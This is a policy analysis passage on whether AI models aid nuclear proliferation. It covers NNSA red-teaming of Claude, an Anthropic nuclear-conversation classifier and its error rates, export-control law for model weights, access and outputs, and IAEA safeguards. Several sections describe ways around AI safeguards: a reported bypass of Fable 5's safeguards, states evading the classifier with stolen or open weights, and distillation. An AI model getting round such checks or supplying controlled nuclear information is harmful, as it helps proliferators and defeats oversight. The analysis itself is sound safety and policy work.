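An exercise with Mythos 5.1 gives more support to the view that AI will close the expertise gap. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologists were plant-disease specialists in two teams and general microbiologists in the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.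 However, every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure what they could have done without it, and no team had to make its plan work in a laboratory or a field.

Nuclear programmes probably gain less from this kind of help than biological ones, because they need much larger plants and scarcer materials. The finding that experts benefit most seems more likely to apply to nuclear work too, since checking an answer takes expertise in either field.

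### The NNSA's tests and the classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. Anthropic placed a leading version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA staff red-teamed it by trying to draw out dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the project that November, a month after President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

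After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations began developing a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and potentially harmful ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they did it without giving each other protected information:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
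2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic wrote artificial test conversations based on NNSA examples, so it did not have to reveal users' data.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the system.

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its overall accuracy, 96.2 per cent.

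These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8 per cent of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless.

Nearly all real nuclear conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. Suppose a million people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude and 20 of them want help with a weapon. The classifier should catch 19 of the 20 if they resemble the test cases, but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A classifier with that rate would still have a 44 per cent chance of passing a test of about 80 harmless prompts without a mistake (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44).

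When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real attempts at misuse, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many attempts the system misses.

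The classifier looks for conversations about weapons development, but much of the engineering in a weapons programme is ordinary industrial work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information that is dangerous by itself is harder to identify in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. Licensing officers face the same difficulty with dual-use machine tools, but they can at least ask for the buyer's name and the machine's location.

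A government might also avoid the classifier by running a model with public or stolen weights on its own computers. Anthropic designed its security to stop most non-state attackers and said in February 2026 that these protections did not cover sophisticated attacks by governments. The classifier is therefore better suited to stopping individuals and small groups than to stopping the state programmes with the best chance of building a weapon.

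### What secrecy hides

The public does not know which tasks Claude performed well in the NNSA's tests, how its successors compared or whether any result alarmed the testers. Much of this secrecy is justified, because a list of dangerous correct answers would help a proliferator. But it makes the silence in the 2026 system cards hard to interpret, because a developer may have found little nuclear risk, left the testing to the government or not tested at all.

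Secrecy also makes the tests themselves harder to design. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies without realistic information about threats struggle to design good evaluations or decide what result should count as dangerous. Government specialists have that information but need access to each new model. Diplomats failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at the 2026 NPT review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

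### How large the effect might be

People who expect AI to lower the barriers substantially can argue that producing nuclear material is itself an engineering problem. A state with money and some industry may lack only a few dozen specialists who know why equipment fails. If a model can do some of their work, the state could build a plant sooner and make fewer suspicious requests for foreign help. Models are also improving quickly, so later ones may not share the weaknesses reviewers found in Mythos 5.1.

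Sceptics can answer that design information has been available for decades, yet few states have built weapons. Governments also hold back for political reasons that AI does not change. Even with perfect advice from a model, a programme must still wait for special steel, building work and test results, and each purchase gives suppliers another chance to notice. Judging by the biological tests, current models help most when someone nearby can spot their mistakes.

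The sceptics have the stronger argument about non-state groups, which have no realistic way to produce nuclear material. Aires Tide suggests that AI does benefit established weapons states, though those states already have weapons. The evidence is weakest for a new state programme, where neither side can cite a direct test.

A controlled trial could test how much AI helps engineers with unfamiliar practical work, without involving weapons. Teams of competent engineers would build and run demanding but harmless industrial equipment outside their own field. Some teams would have ordinary reference materials, some would also have a current AI model, and some would include experienced specialists. The researchers would measure the time to reliable operation and the number of failed attempts, not the quality of the written plan.

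If AI substantially lowers the barriers, the AI-assisted beginners should close most of the gap with the specialists in the workshop. If AI adds little, these beginners should write better plans than the unaided teams but take nearly as long to get the equipment working. A government could run a similar comparison on classified tasks and publish only how much of the gap AI closed.

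## Applying controls on software and knowledge to AI models

The control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) do not mention AI models. General definitions of software and technology therefore determine whether a company needs a nuclear export licence to send a model abroad or let a foreign engineer use it. Those definitions suit computer programs and engineering drawings much better than AI models.

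### Software, technology and what the rules leave out

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines define software as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. The medium is whatever stores the program, such as a disk, so a company can transfer software by download as well as by post. Software needs a licence only if it matches a list entry, and the entries typically cover programs specially designed or modified for listed equipment.

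An AI model's weights are numbers that a separate program reads and uses in calculations. That program is clearly software, but developers often give such programs away and no NSG entry covers them. Like a table of machine-tool corrections, the weights alone may not be a program. A government could argue, however, that the weights and the program form one piece of software because neither is useful without the other. The NSG has not published a ruling on whether weights are software.

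The NSG defines technology as "specific information required for" the development, production or use of a listed item. It includes technical data, such as blueprints and formulae, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. A lecture on metallurgy does not count as technology because it is not specific to any listed item. The NSG does not define "required", so one official might apply the word only to information without which nobody could make the item, and another to everything an engineer would need to know while making it.

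The controls on software and technology do not apply to anything "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so an ordinary textbook qualifies. The technology controls also exclude basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles. This exclusion covers a physicist who measures how atomic nuclei absorb neutrons, but not an engineer who uses the results to design a listed component. The software controls also exclude programs that shops sell from stock without restriction and that buyers can install without much help.

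Technology often crosses borders through email, video calls or conversation, which export-control officials call intangible transfers. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) endorsed a document on these transfers at their July 2025 Plenary in Cape Town. According to the NSG's *Good Practices* page, the document describes practical measures for limiting unlicensed transfers of technology that the NSG already controls. Following it may help a government notice sooner when a controlled drawing is emailed abroad, but it gives the government no new grounds for licensing an AI model.

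### Five cases

"Settled" in this table means that the NSG's agreed wording leaves little room for argument.

| Case | Settled | Still a matter of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised nuclear engineering model sent abroad | Unpublished information required for a listed item needs a licence in any format | Whether weights trained on that information contain it |
| A general model with downloadable weights | No entry covers it, and software that anyone may pass on is outside the controls | Whether conditions in the developer's licence remove the exclusion |
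| The same model reached through a website | The user receives neither the weights nor the program | Whether access is itself a transfer |
| A model's answer to a foreign user | The content of the answer matters, whoever or whatever wrote it | Who the exporter is, and whether a new combination of public facts is still public |
| Rented computing in another country | The NSG's lists cover neither general-purpose AI chips nor computing time | Whether a catch-all control applies to a service |

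### A model trained on confidential designs

Suppose a company makes grinding machines that are accurate enough to be on the dual-use list. It fine-tunes (further trains) a language model on its design files and repair records so that technicians can ask the model questions. A foreign customer then asks for a copy of the model.

The design files are controlled technology, so the company would need a licence to email them to the customer. A licence for the grinding machine would cover the repair manual but not the design files. It could reasonably cover a model trained only on the manual, but not one also trained on the design files.

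If the customer can recover the details of the drawing by questioning the model, sending the model's weights has the same effect as sending the drawing. This is true even though nobody can read a drawing in the weights, which the company might cite to argue that it is exporting only numbers. Licensing engineers could question the model before shipment to see whether it reveals the design details. But even if they failed to extract them, the customer might succeed later, with months to try.

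The licensing authority could also treat the model as software under entry 1.D.2, since the company modified it specially for work on a listed machine tool. Unlike the argument about technology, this one requires that a model count as software.

The case for control is much weaker if the company trains its model only on textbooks and published safety reports. Every fact in the training material is then in the public domain, even if the company keeps the weights private. A licence would be necessary only if the model could work out controlled information that none of those publications contained.

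In the United States, three agencies could have a role in controlling AI models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items. A model that gave advice on fuel fabrication and grinding machines could therefore need approval from both Energy and Commerce.

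### Downloadable weights

No entry in the NSG's software and technology controls covers a general AI model whose weights anyone may download and pass on. Even if one did, the public-domain exclusion would probably apply.

Some developers attach conditions when they publish weights. A ban on using the model for weapons work restricts only its use, so the model might still count as public. But a ban on passing the weights to certain countries restricts further dissemination, which on a literal reading puts the model outside the exclusion. A developer that tries to keep its model away from a suspect country could therefore have more export-control obligations than one that attaches no conditions.

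The exclusion also covers software that "has been" made available, but the NSG's text does not address publication itself. The grinding-machine company should not assume that it could avoid a licence by posting its fine-tuned model on a public website. A government could reasonably treat the upload as an unlicensed transfer of the design information, though it could not recall copies already downloaded.

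The United States came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department created a new entry, 4E091, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. As King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains, the entry excluded all open-weight models. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computational operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that total:

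10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, however, describes this as a decision not to enforce the rule's new requirements, which is not quite the same as repealing them.

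Even this broad rule, which the department designed to slow China's progress in AI, did not restrict published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls help only at certain points in the supply chain. Weights are easier to control while they stay private, but anyone with access to the file could copy it quickly. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which could be copied in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

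### Access through a website

Most people use the strongest AI models through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the developer's servers. In a June 2026 case about cybersecurity, the US government treated this access as an export.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company disputed how serious the problem was. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump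 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without first making a public rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for foreign nationals of every country.

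The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a hosted model is an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. In 2016 the department explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A person who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights or source code.

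The government's best reply is that enough access to a model could transfer much of what it can do through distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

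Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order's legal framework plausible on its face but shares the doubt about access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software online. The vote is reasonable evidence about past practice, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

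In Britain and Canada, the controls depend on what information a foreign user can access. Under the UK government's *Export of technology* guidance, a person in Britain who makes controlled technology available to someone overseas is an exporter. The destination is the recipient's location, whatever route the data takes. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters no 1159*, the test is likewise whether anyone outside Canada has access to controlled technology. Both rules would apply if the grinding-machine company put its model online and a foreign customer could extract the design details. Neither clearly applies to a general model just because foreigners can use it.

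### Answers to foreign users

Even if access to a model is not an export, a particular answer from it may be. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already covers answers, because its definitions of controlled information depend on content and make no exception for machine-generated text. The NSG's definition of technology also depends on content and makes no such exception.

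The same model can give both controlled and uncontrolled answers. An explanation of why fast-spinning rotors need careful balancing repeats what textbooks contain, so it is in the public domain. Advice on setting up an ordinary lathe is not technology as the NSG defines it, because the lathe is not on its control list. An answer that gives unpublished details required to build a listed grinding machine is controlled, even if the user asked an innocent question.

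The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert in US arms export rules to test whether current AI models produce controlled information. It asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Just Security reports that every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it did not publish the categories, so the test provides no direct evidence about nuclear equipment. Still, the results make it harder for developers to assume that their models never produce controlled information.

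The public-domain exclusion covers much of what a model writes, but perhaps not all, because a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, or reason beyond them. Just Security argues that such an answer is not "published" under American law, since the model wrote it for one person. A developer could object that rearranging public facts does not create a secret, and that a librarian who found the same facts for a reader would not need a licence. This objection is strong if the answer only collects facts, but weak if the model has solved an engineering problem that the published sources left open. The NSG's definition, which depends on whether the information has been made available without restrictions, does not distinguish between these two cases.

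Applying export controls also requires identifying the exporter. The foreign user is the recipient, so the Just Security article describes the company that developed and deployed the model as the most defensible choice. American civil penalties for export violations do not require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. Neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question when the article appeared.

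Nationality also complicates these controls. Under American law, an answer to a South African engineer in Houston could be a deemed export to South Africa. Under the general British rule, an answer to the same engineer in London would not be an export, because the engineer is in Britain. A chat service can estimate a user's location, which users can disguise, but it usually cannot reliably check nationality.

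Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours. Suppose a provider receives a million questions a year on nuclear engineering, and a filter sends one in a thousand to an expert who needs three hours for each. The reviews would take 3,000 hours a year, or about two full-time staff. If the filter is less precise and sends one in ten, the provider would need nearly 190 staff. In both cases, users whose questions are reviewed wait hours for an answer that normally takes seconds, unless the provider sends it before the expert has finished.

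The same question arises with foreign employees of AI companies, who may use unreleased models that have fewer safeguards than the public versions. It is easier to manage in this case because the company knows who these people are, so it can screen them, log their questions and restrict certain projects. Universities and defence firms already do this under formal plans for handling controlled technology.

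### Rented computing abroad

A weapons programme that cannot buy advanced chips might rent time on them in another country. It could run simulations there, or download a general model and fine-tune it on its own files. The chips stay in the data centre, and the model's developer may never know how the model is being used. The NSG's guidelines were not written for this arrangement, and the best examples of controls on it come from American rules aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

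Those rules have expanded in steps. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a site in another country. The January 2025 rule included a warning to providers of computing services to look out for foreign customers training models covered by its new entry. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) required certain applicants for chip licences to list remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and North Korea. Data-centre operators also had to screen their customers.

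That rule's conditions cover models as well as chips. Baker McKenzie explains that when a licensed operator rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission. Prohibited users must not have remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The United States restricts some weights through hardware licences, although it has dropped its plan to list weights directly.

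A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls through data centres in third countries.

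Data centres are easier to control than weights because they are large, need a steady supply of chips, and bill their customers. But a small team that asks an existing model for engineering advice uses far less computing power than a company training a new one, and its use might never count as "significant". A front company in a country that the rule does not cover could also rent the chips in its own name. The American approach would therefore do more to slow the training of a large rival model than to stop a weapons programme from using one.

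A firm that rents a foreign server can also export information to the country where the server is, if it lets someone there open the files. Under the British guidance, the server's location does not determine the destination. If a British engineering firm stores controlled drawings in a data centre abroad and only its staff in Britain can open them, storage alone does not make that country the recipient.

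### What the NSG could change

Whether a control on AI models would meet the NSG's test of controllability depends mainly on who holds the weights.

| Option | Model on a company's servers | Private weights | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Workable, with repeated testing | Workable until someone leaks a copy | No effect |
| Agreed duties for developers | Workable while the company complies | Can improve security and testing before release | No effect on existing copies |
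| Catch-all notice | Workable against an identified customer | Workable against an identified recipient | No effect, because there is no sale to stop |
| Entry for specialised models | Workable if the provider checks its users | Workable until someone leaks a copy | No effect on existing copies |

A capability threshold would cover general models above a certain level. Training computation is the easiest measure to check, but it is a poor guide to a model's ability in nuclear engineering. Developers often estimate training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of engineering files would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 240,000 times fewer than the American threshold of 10²⁶. Unless officials also counted the computation used to train the original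 model, the threshold would cover general models used for routine office work but miss this specialised one.

A test of nuclear engineering skill would be a more relevant measure, but the most useful questions might be classified, in which case companies could not check their own products against the limit as machine-tool makers do. Scores also vary by chance. If the limit were 80 correct answers out of 100, a model that averages 78 would reach it more than one time in three. Developers would need new tests after each update, and a user could later improve a model that had scored below the limit. Published weights would remain exempt unless the NSG also rewrote its public-domain exclusion, which protects ordinary science as well.

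Placing duties on developers would avoid the need for a fixed limit. Governments could agree that companies should protect their weights from theft, check the identity of customers who want advanced help with sensitive engineering, and let government specialists test models before release. Testing is especially important for open models, because nobody can recall them after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels, like any other developer.

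The NSG could set out these duties in another good-practice document, which would need consensus but no change to the control lists. It would not be binding, and the NSG has little experience with companies that sell no nuclear or industrial goods. The American example is hard to copy because the Trump administration reportedly finished its "voluntary" framework for the most capable models in August 2026 without publishing it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Other NSG members would need to know both before they could agree on joint testing.

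If the United States required a licence to publish model weights, the requirement could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

Membership is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because China and Brazil both belong to the NSG. A duty that all its members adopted would cover recent model publishers in both countries, which a rule in the United States alone would not do. Lawfare reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the June 2026 order, under a licence that lets anyone download and run the model. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order did not cause Z.ai's release, since the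 company could not have trained a model overnight, but the release gave foreign users who had lost Fable an alternative almost at once.

Under a catch-all notice, a company would need a licence to serve a particular customer because the government suspects a link to a nuclear explosive activity. The NSG's definition of that activity includes research and design, so a government could act before the customer starts building. The June 2026 letter used a similar legal tool but named two models and applied to every foreigner. A notice that named one laboratory or front company would not affect other users, and the provider could comply by closing an account.

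The main doubt is whether the catch-all covers services. The NSG wrote it for "items", and the guidelines otherwise deal with equipment, materials, software and technology. Older European Union guidance, in EU Monitor's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means*, applies the EU's catch-all to intangible transfers of unlisted technology. That would cover a model's answers more easily than access to the model or rented computing. NSG members could remove the doubt by agreeing that their catch-all includes model access and rented computing. They already encourage one another to share information about catch-all refusals, and could use that information to warn other providers when a suspect customer looks for a new account. These measures would not help if the authorities do not know about the customer, or if the customer has already downloaded a model.

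An entry for specialised models would have the clearest technical basis. It could cover weights that a developer has trained or modified using controlled technology, if a user can recover that technology from the model. Officials would examine the training files and query the model, without having to measure its general ability. Few organisations hold training files that contain controlled technology, and most of those organisations already deal with licensing authorities. The entry would not cover models trained only on published material. The NSG could place the entry beside its existing software controls and add a note that weights count as software when a program can run them.

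The entry would bring few new exports under control, because it would mostly confirm what a careful authority can already conclude from the definition of technology. Its benefit would be to lead 48 governments to the same conclusion about the grinding-machine company's model. It would not affect a state that downloads a general model and trains it at home on its own engineers' files, because no supplier would have exported anything the entry covers.

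## Updating what states report and what the IAEA can detect

A supplier's export controls cannot stop a state from making a nuclear component at home on machines it already owns. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to detect that work, and it relies heavily on what the state reports under its Additional Protocol. Two technical annexes to the protocol specify which manufacturing and trade a state must report. Both date from 1997, and the IAEA's Board of Governors has never used its power to update them.

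### What the annexes require

Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods or flasks for irradiated fuel, and building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). Once a year, a state reports each location where these activities take place and the scale of the work. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials for reactors, enrichment plants and other nuclear facilities. Every quarter, the state reports what it has exported from that list, how much, when, and where the recipient intends to use it. It has to confirm an import only if the IAEA asks.

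*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes how the IAEA uses these reports. Analysts compare one state's exports with another's imports and check both against public trade data. If the trade data show a nuclear export that the state did not report, the IAEA can write to the government for an explanation and, if necessary, request complementary access, a visit to a place outside routine inspection. Analysts also use the reports to work out when an activity started or stopped, and some of these timelines have contradicted other information given to the IAEA.

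Gaps in the reports are not always deliberate. A 2023 panel of safeguards specialists noted that states sometimes leave out parts of larger plants, or a component that went to a laboratory, because they do not think they need to declare them (summarised in Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023, *Panel Discussion*).

### What Annex II leaves out

The protocol's negotiators took Annex II from the trigger list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as it stood in the mid-1990s, mainly to avoid negotiating a new list. The NSG has kept revising its list. Sevini and colleagues count ten items added between 1997 and 2019 that Annex II still lacks.

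| Year added to the trigger list | Items missing from Annex II |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems that convert uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields for reactors; neutron measurement systems for reprocessing plants; solidification or liquefaction stations for enrichment plants; ammonia synthesis converters for heavy-water plants |

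Four of the ten were added to the trigger list in the year the Board approved the model protocol, so Annex II was out of date almost from the start. A supplier must get a safeguards commitment from the buyer before exporting any of these items, but its government does not have to report the sale to the IAEA.

Some existing entries in Annex II are out of date. Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, points out that the entry for reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so a state could overlook a pump certified under a newer code. Annex II also does not reflect the NSG's 2013 decision to raise the maximum diameter for centrifuges from 400 mm to 650 mm. On a literal reading, a state does not have to report exporting a 500 mm rotor tube. The same gap affects manufacturing, because Annex I defines most of its activities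 by reference to items in Annex II. A government acting in good faith would probably report the tube anyway, but a government that left it out could defend the omission.

Annex II does not cover technology. A company that emails the production drawings for a trigger-list pump to a foreign customer needs an export licence, but its government has no duty to report the transfer to the IAEA. States do have to describe certain nuclear research within their borders. These descriptions may reveal that a project exists, but not who abroad is helping with it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has looked for such links by searching scientific publications for international collaboration on Annex I subjects.

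Mayhew also reports on a study by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) that examined 38 technologies and presented 12 as case studies. Some, such as the electrorefiners that some advanced reprocessing methods rely on, are becoming more important as technology develops. The negotiators knowingly left out others. An early draft of Annex I included facilities that recover tritium or make beryllium metal, both of which have civilian uses, but they dropped these facilities when they could not agree.

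### The amendment rule in Article 16

Changing a treaty normally requires the consent of each party, which would be slow for a protocol in force in more than 140 states. Article 16 of the model protocol provides a shorter route for the annexes:

1. The Board sets up a working group of experts to consider a proposed change. Any IAEA member can take part, including those without a seat on the Board.
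2. The group reports its advice, normally by consensus. The advice has no legal effect.
3. The Board decides whether to amend the annex.
4. The change takes effect four months later in every Additional Protocol.

The rule was a compromise. Some governments had wanted every party, or the IAEA's full membership, to approve amendments, while others feared this would take too long. Belgium proposed the open working group so that states outside the Board would still have a say. The negotiators also rejected proposals to limit the title of Annex II to items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so the Board could add dual-use goods.

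According to Goodman and Stern, nobody had made a formal proposal under Article 16 by 2023, and there is no public sign of one since. The closest attempt came in 2006, when the IAEA's Secretariat suggested a review to a Board committee looking for ways to strengthen safeguards. The committee could not agree on any recommendations, partly because politics drove the process from the beginning, according to Mayhew.

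Sevini and colleagues report that governments and the Secretariat would each prefer the other to act first, and that some resistance may come from a fear of having to amend national laws. States outside the NSG may also suspect that its members want to impose their export-control list on everyone else. Laura Rockwood of the Open Nuclear Network responded to that suspicion at the launch of the VCDNP study, stressing that the annexes give the IAEA information and do not control exports, according to VCDNP's *Virtual Report Rollout*. She is right, but a government has to learn of a sale before it can report it, and for many that would mean new rules for exporters.

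The speed of Article 16 may make governments cautious. A state that does not sit on the Board could have new reporting duties four months after a decision in which it had no vote. The longer the rule goes unused, the more political any attempt to use it looks.

The 2023 panel suggested starting with informal talks between the Secretariat and a few countries that hold the relevant technology, then bringing in more countries and invoking Article 16 only near the end. This would let experts settle the technical wording before diplomats took positions on it. But most of the first participants would be NSG members, so other governments might feel they were being asked to approve a finished text. Inviting a few states from outside the NSG at the start would slow the early talks but make the result easier to defend.

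For now, governments are putting more effort into persuading states to join the Additional Protocol than into updating it. In April 2026 the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2026) called for universal adoption of the protocol but did not mention its annexes.

### A component made at home

If a state with an Additional Protocol imports rotor tubes for gas centrifuges from another such state, the supplier's government reports the shipment to the IAEA within months, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm it. The IAEA then knows what arrived and where the importing state plans to use it, perhaps long before a plant opens.

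If the state makes the tubes itself, it has no shipment to report, but it must declare the workshop under Annex I. This applies whether the workshop machines, winds or prints the tubes, because the duty covers every method of manufacture. An honest declaration can give the IAEA more information than an import record, since it shows that the country can make more tubes. The difficulty is that a state may conceal the workshop.

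| Source of information | Imported tubes | Tubes made at home and declared | Tubes made at home in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's export report | Item, quantity, date and place of use | None | None |
| Annual Annex I declaration | None for the tubes themselves | Location and scale of production | Missing |
| Trade records | The tubes | Machines and materials, if imported | Machines and materials, if imported |
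| Visit | The place of intended use | The workshop | The workshop, if something leads inspectors to it |
| Environmental sample | Traces of uranium once the tubes are in use | The same | The same |

The secret workshop removes the clearest early signal, a report from a foreign government with no reason to hide the sale. The remaining trade records are harder to interpret. Goodman and Stern note that makers of rotor tubes typically use flow-forming or filament-winding machines, which are on the NSG's dual-use list but not in Annex II. Customs data might show that the state bought such a machine, but customs categories are broad, and aerospace firms buy the same equipment.

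The IAEA can request access to places that a state has not declared, but it has to know which building to ask for. In satellite images, a small workshop making centrifuge parts looks like any other small machine shop. Environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and send the swipes to a laboratory, is very good at finding traces of uranium, but a workshop that handles only other metals or carbon fibre leaves none. Sampling would become useful later, at the plant where the centrifuges spin uranium gas. Domestic manufacture can therefore delay detection of a secret enrichment programme until the plant is running.

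How much 3D printing adds to this problem depends on what the printer replaces. Buying a filament-winding machine looks suspicious in a country with no aerospace industry, whereas a metal printer could be for making dental implants. But a state could avoid the suspicious purchase only if printed parts worked well enough to replace those from specialised machines, which is still in doubt for parts that spin at high speed. For less demanding components, printing could already replace some imports that would have left a record.

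Sevini and colleagues mention 3D printing of certain nuclear components as a possible new entry in Annex I. The entry would add nothing for items that Annex I already covers, because printing them already counts as manufacture. It would help with equipment that states must report exporting but not producing, such as reactor coolant pumps. It would make more sense to list those components regardless of how they are made, since an entry limited to printing would not cover the same part cut on a five-axis mill.

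A state without an Additional Protocol makes no Annex I declaration for the IAEA to check, and inspectors have much less access there. Supplier reports are then among the few outside sources on what the state is buying, and there are none for goods the state makes itself. The proposed US–Saudi nuclear agreement would limit access in a similar way, allowing inspections only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. In the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), eleven governments urged all suppliers to make an Additional Protocol a condition of new nuclear supply. That would do more to address secret workshops than any change to the annexes, but only in states that still want to buy nuclear goods.

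### How the IAEA uses AI

The IAEA collects far more information than its staff can examine closely. In 2025 it had almost 1,400 cameras in service at nuclear sites, bought over 2,800 satellite images and took close to 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The best-documented use of AI is in reviewing camera footage. At power stations with Canadian-designed CANDU reactors, operators move spent fuel in large casks from cooling ponds to dry storage, and inspectors have to find each movement in long stretches of footage where little happens. The older software flags anything that moves. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024), IAEA staff describe training neural networks to recognise the casks themselves. Servers process footage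 as it arrives from the plant, the review software marks likely cask movements, and an inspector checks them. Thomas and colleagues call the system's accuracy "far superior" to that of motion detection, but their summary gives no figures.

*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* describes an earlier test, in which developers trained a model on about 1,900 images and tested it on 475 others. The model achieved a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent. This measure combines precision (the share of flagged objects that really are casks) and recall (the share of casks that the model finds) across all the model's settings. Inspectors can set the model to flag more objects, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. The result therefore does not mean that the model finds 93 per cent of casks, and it does not give a false-alarm rate.

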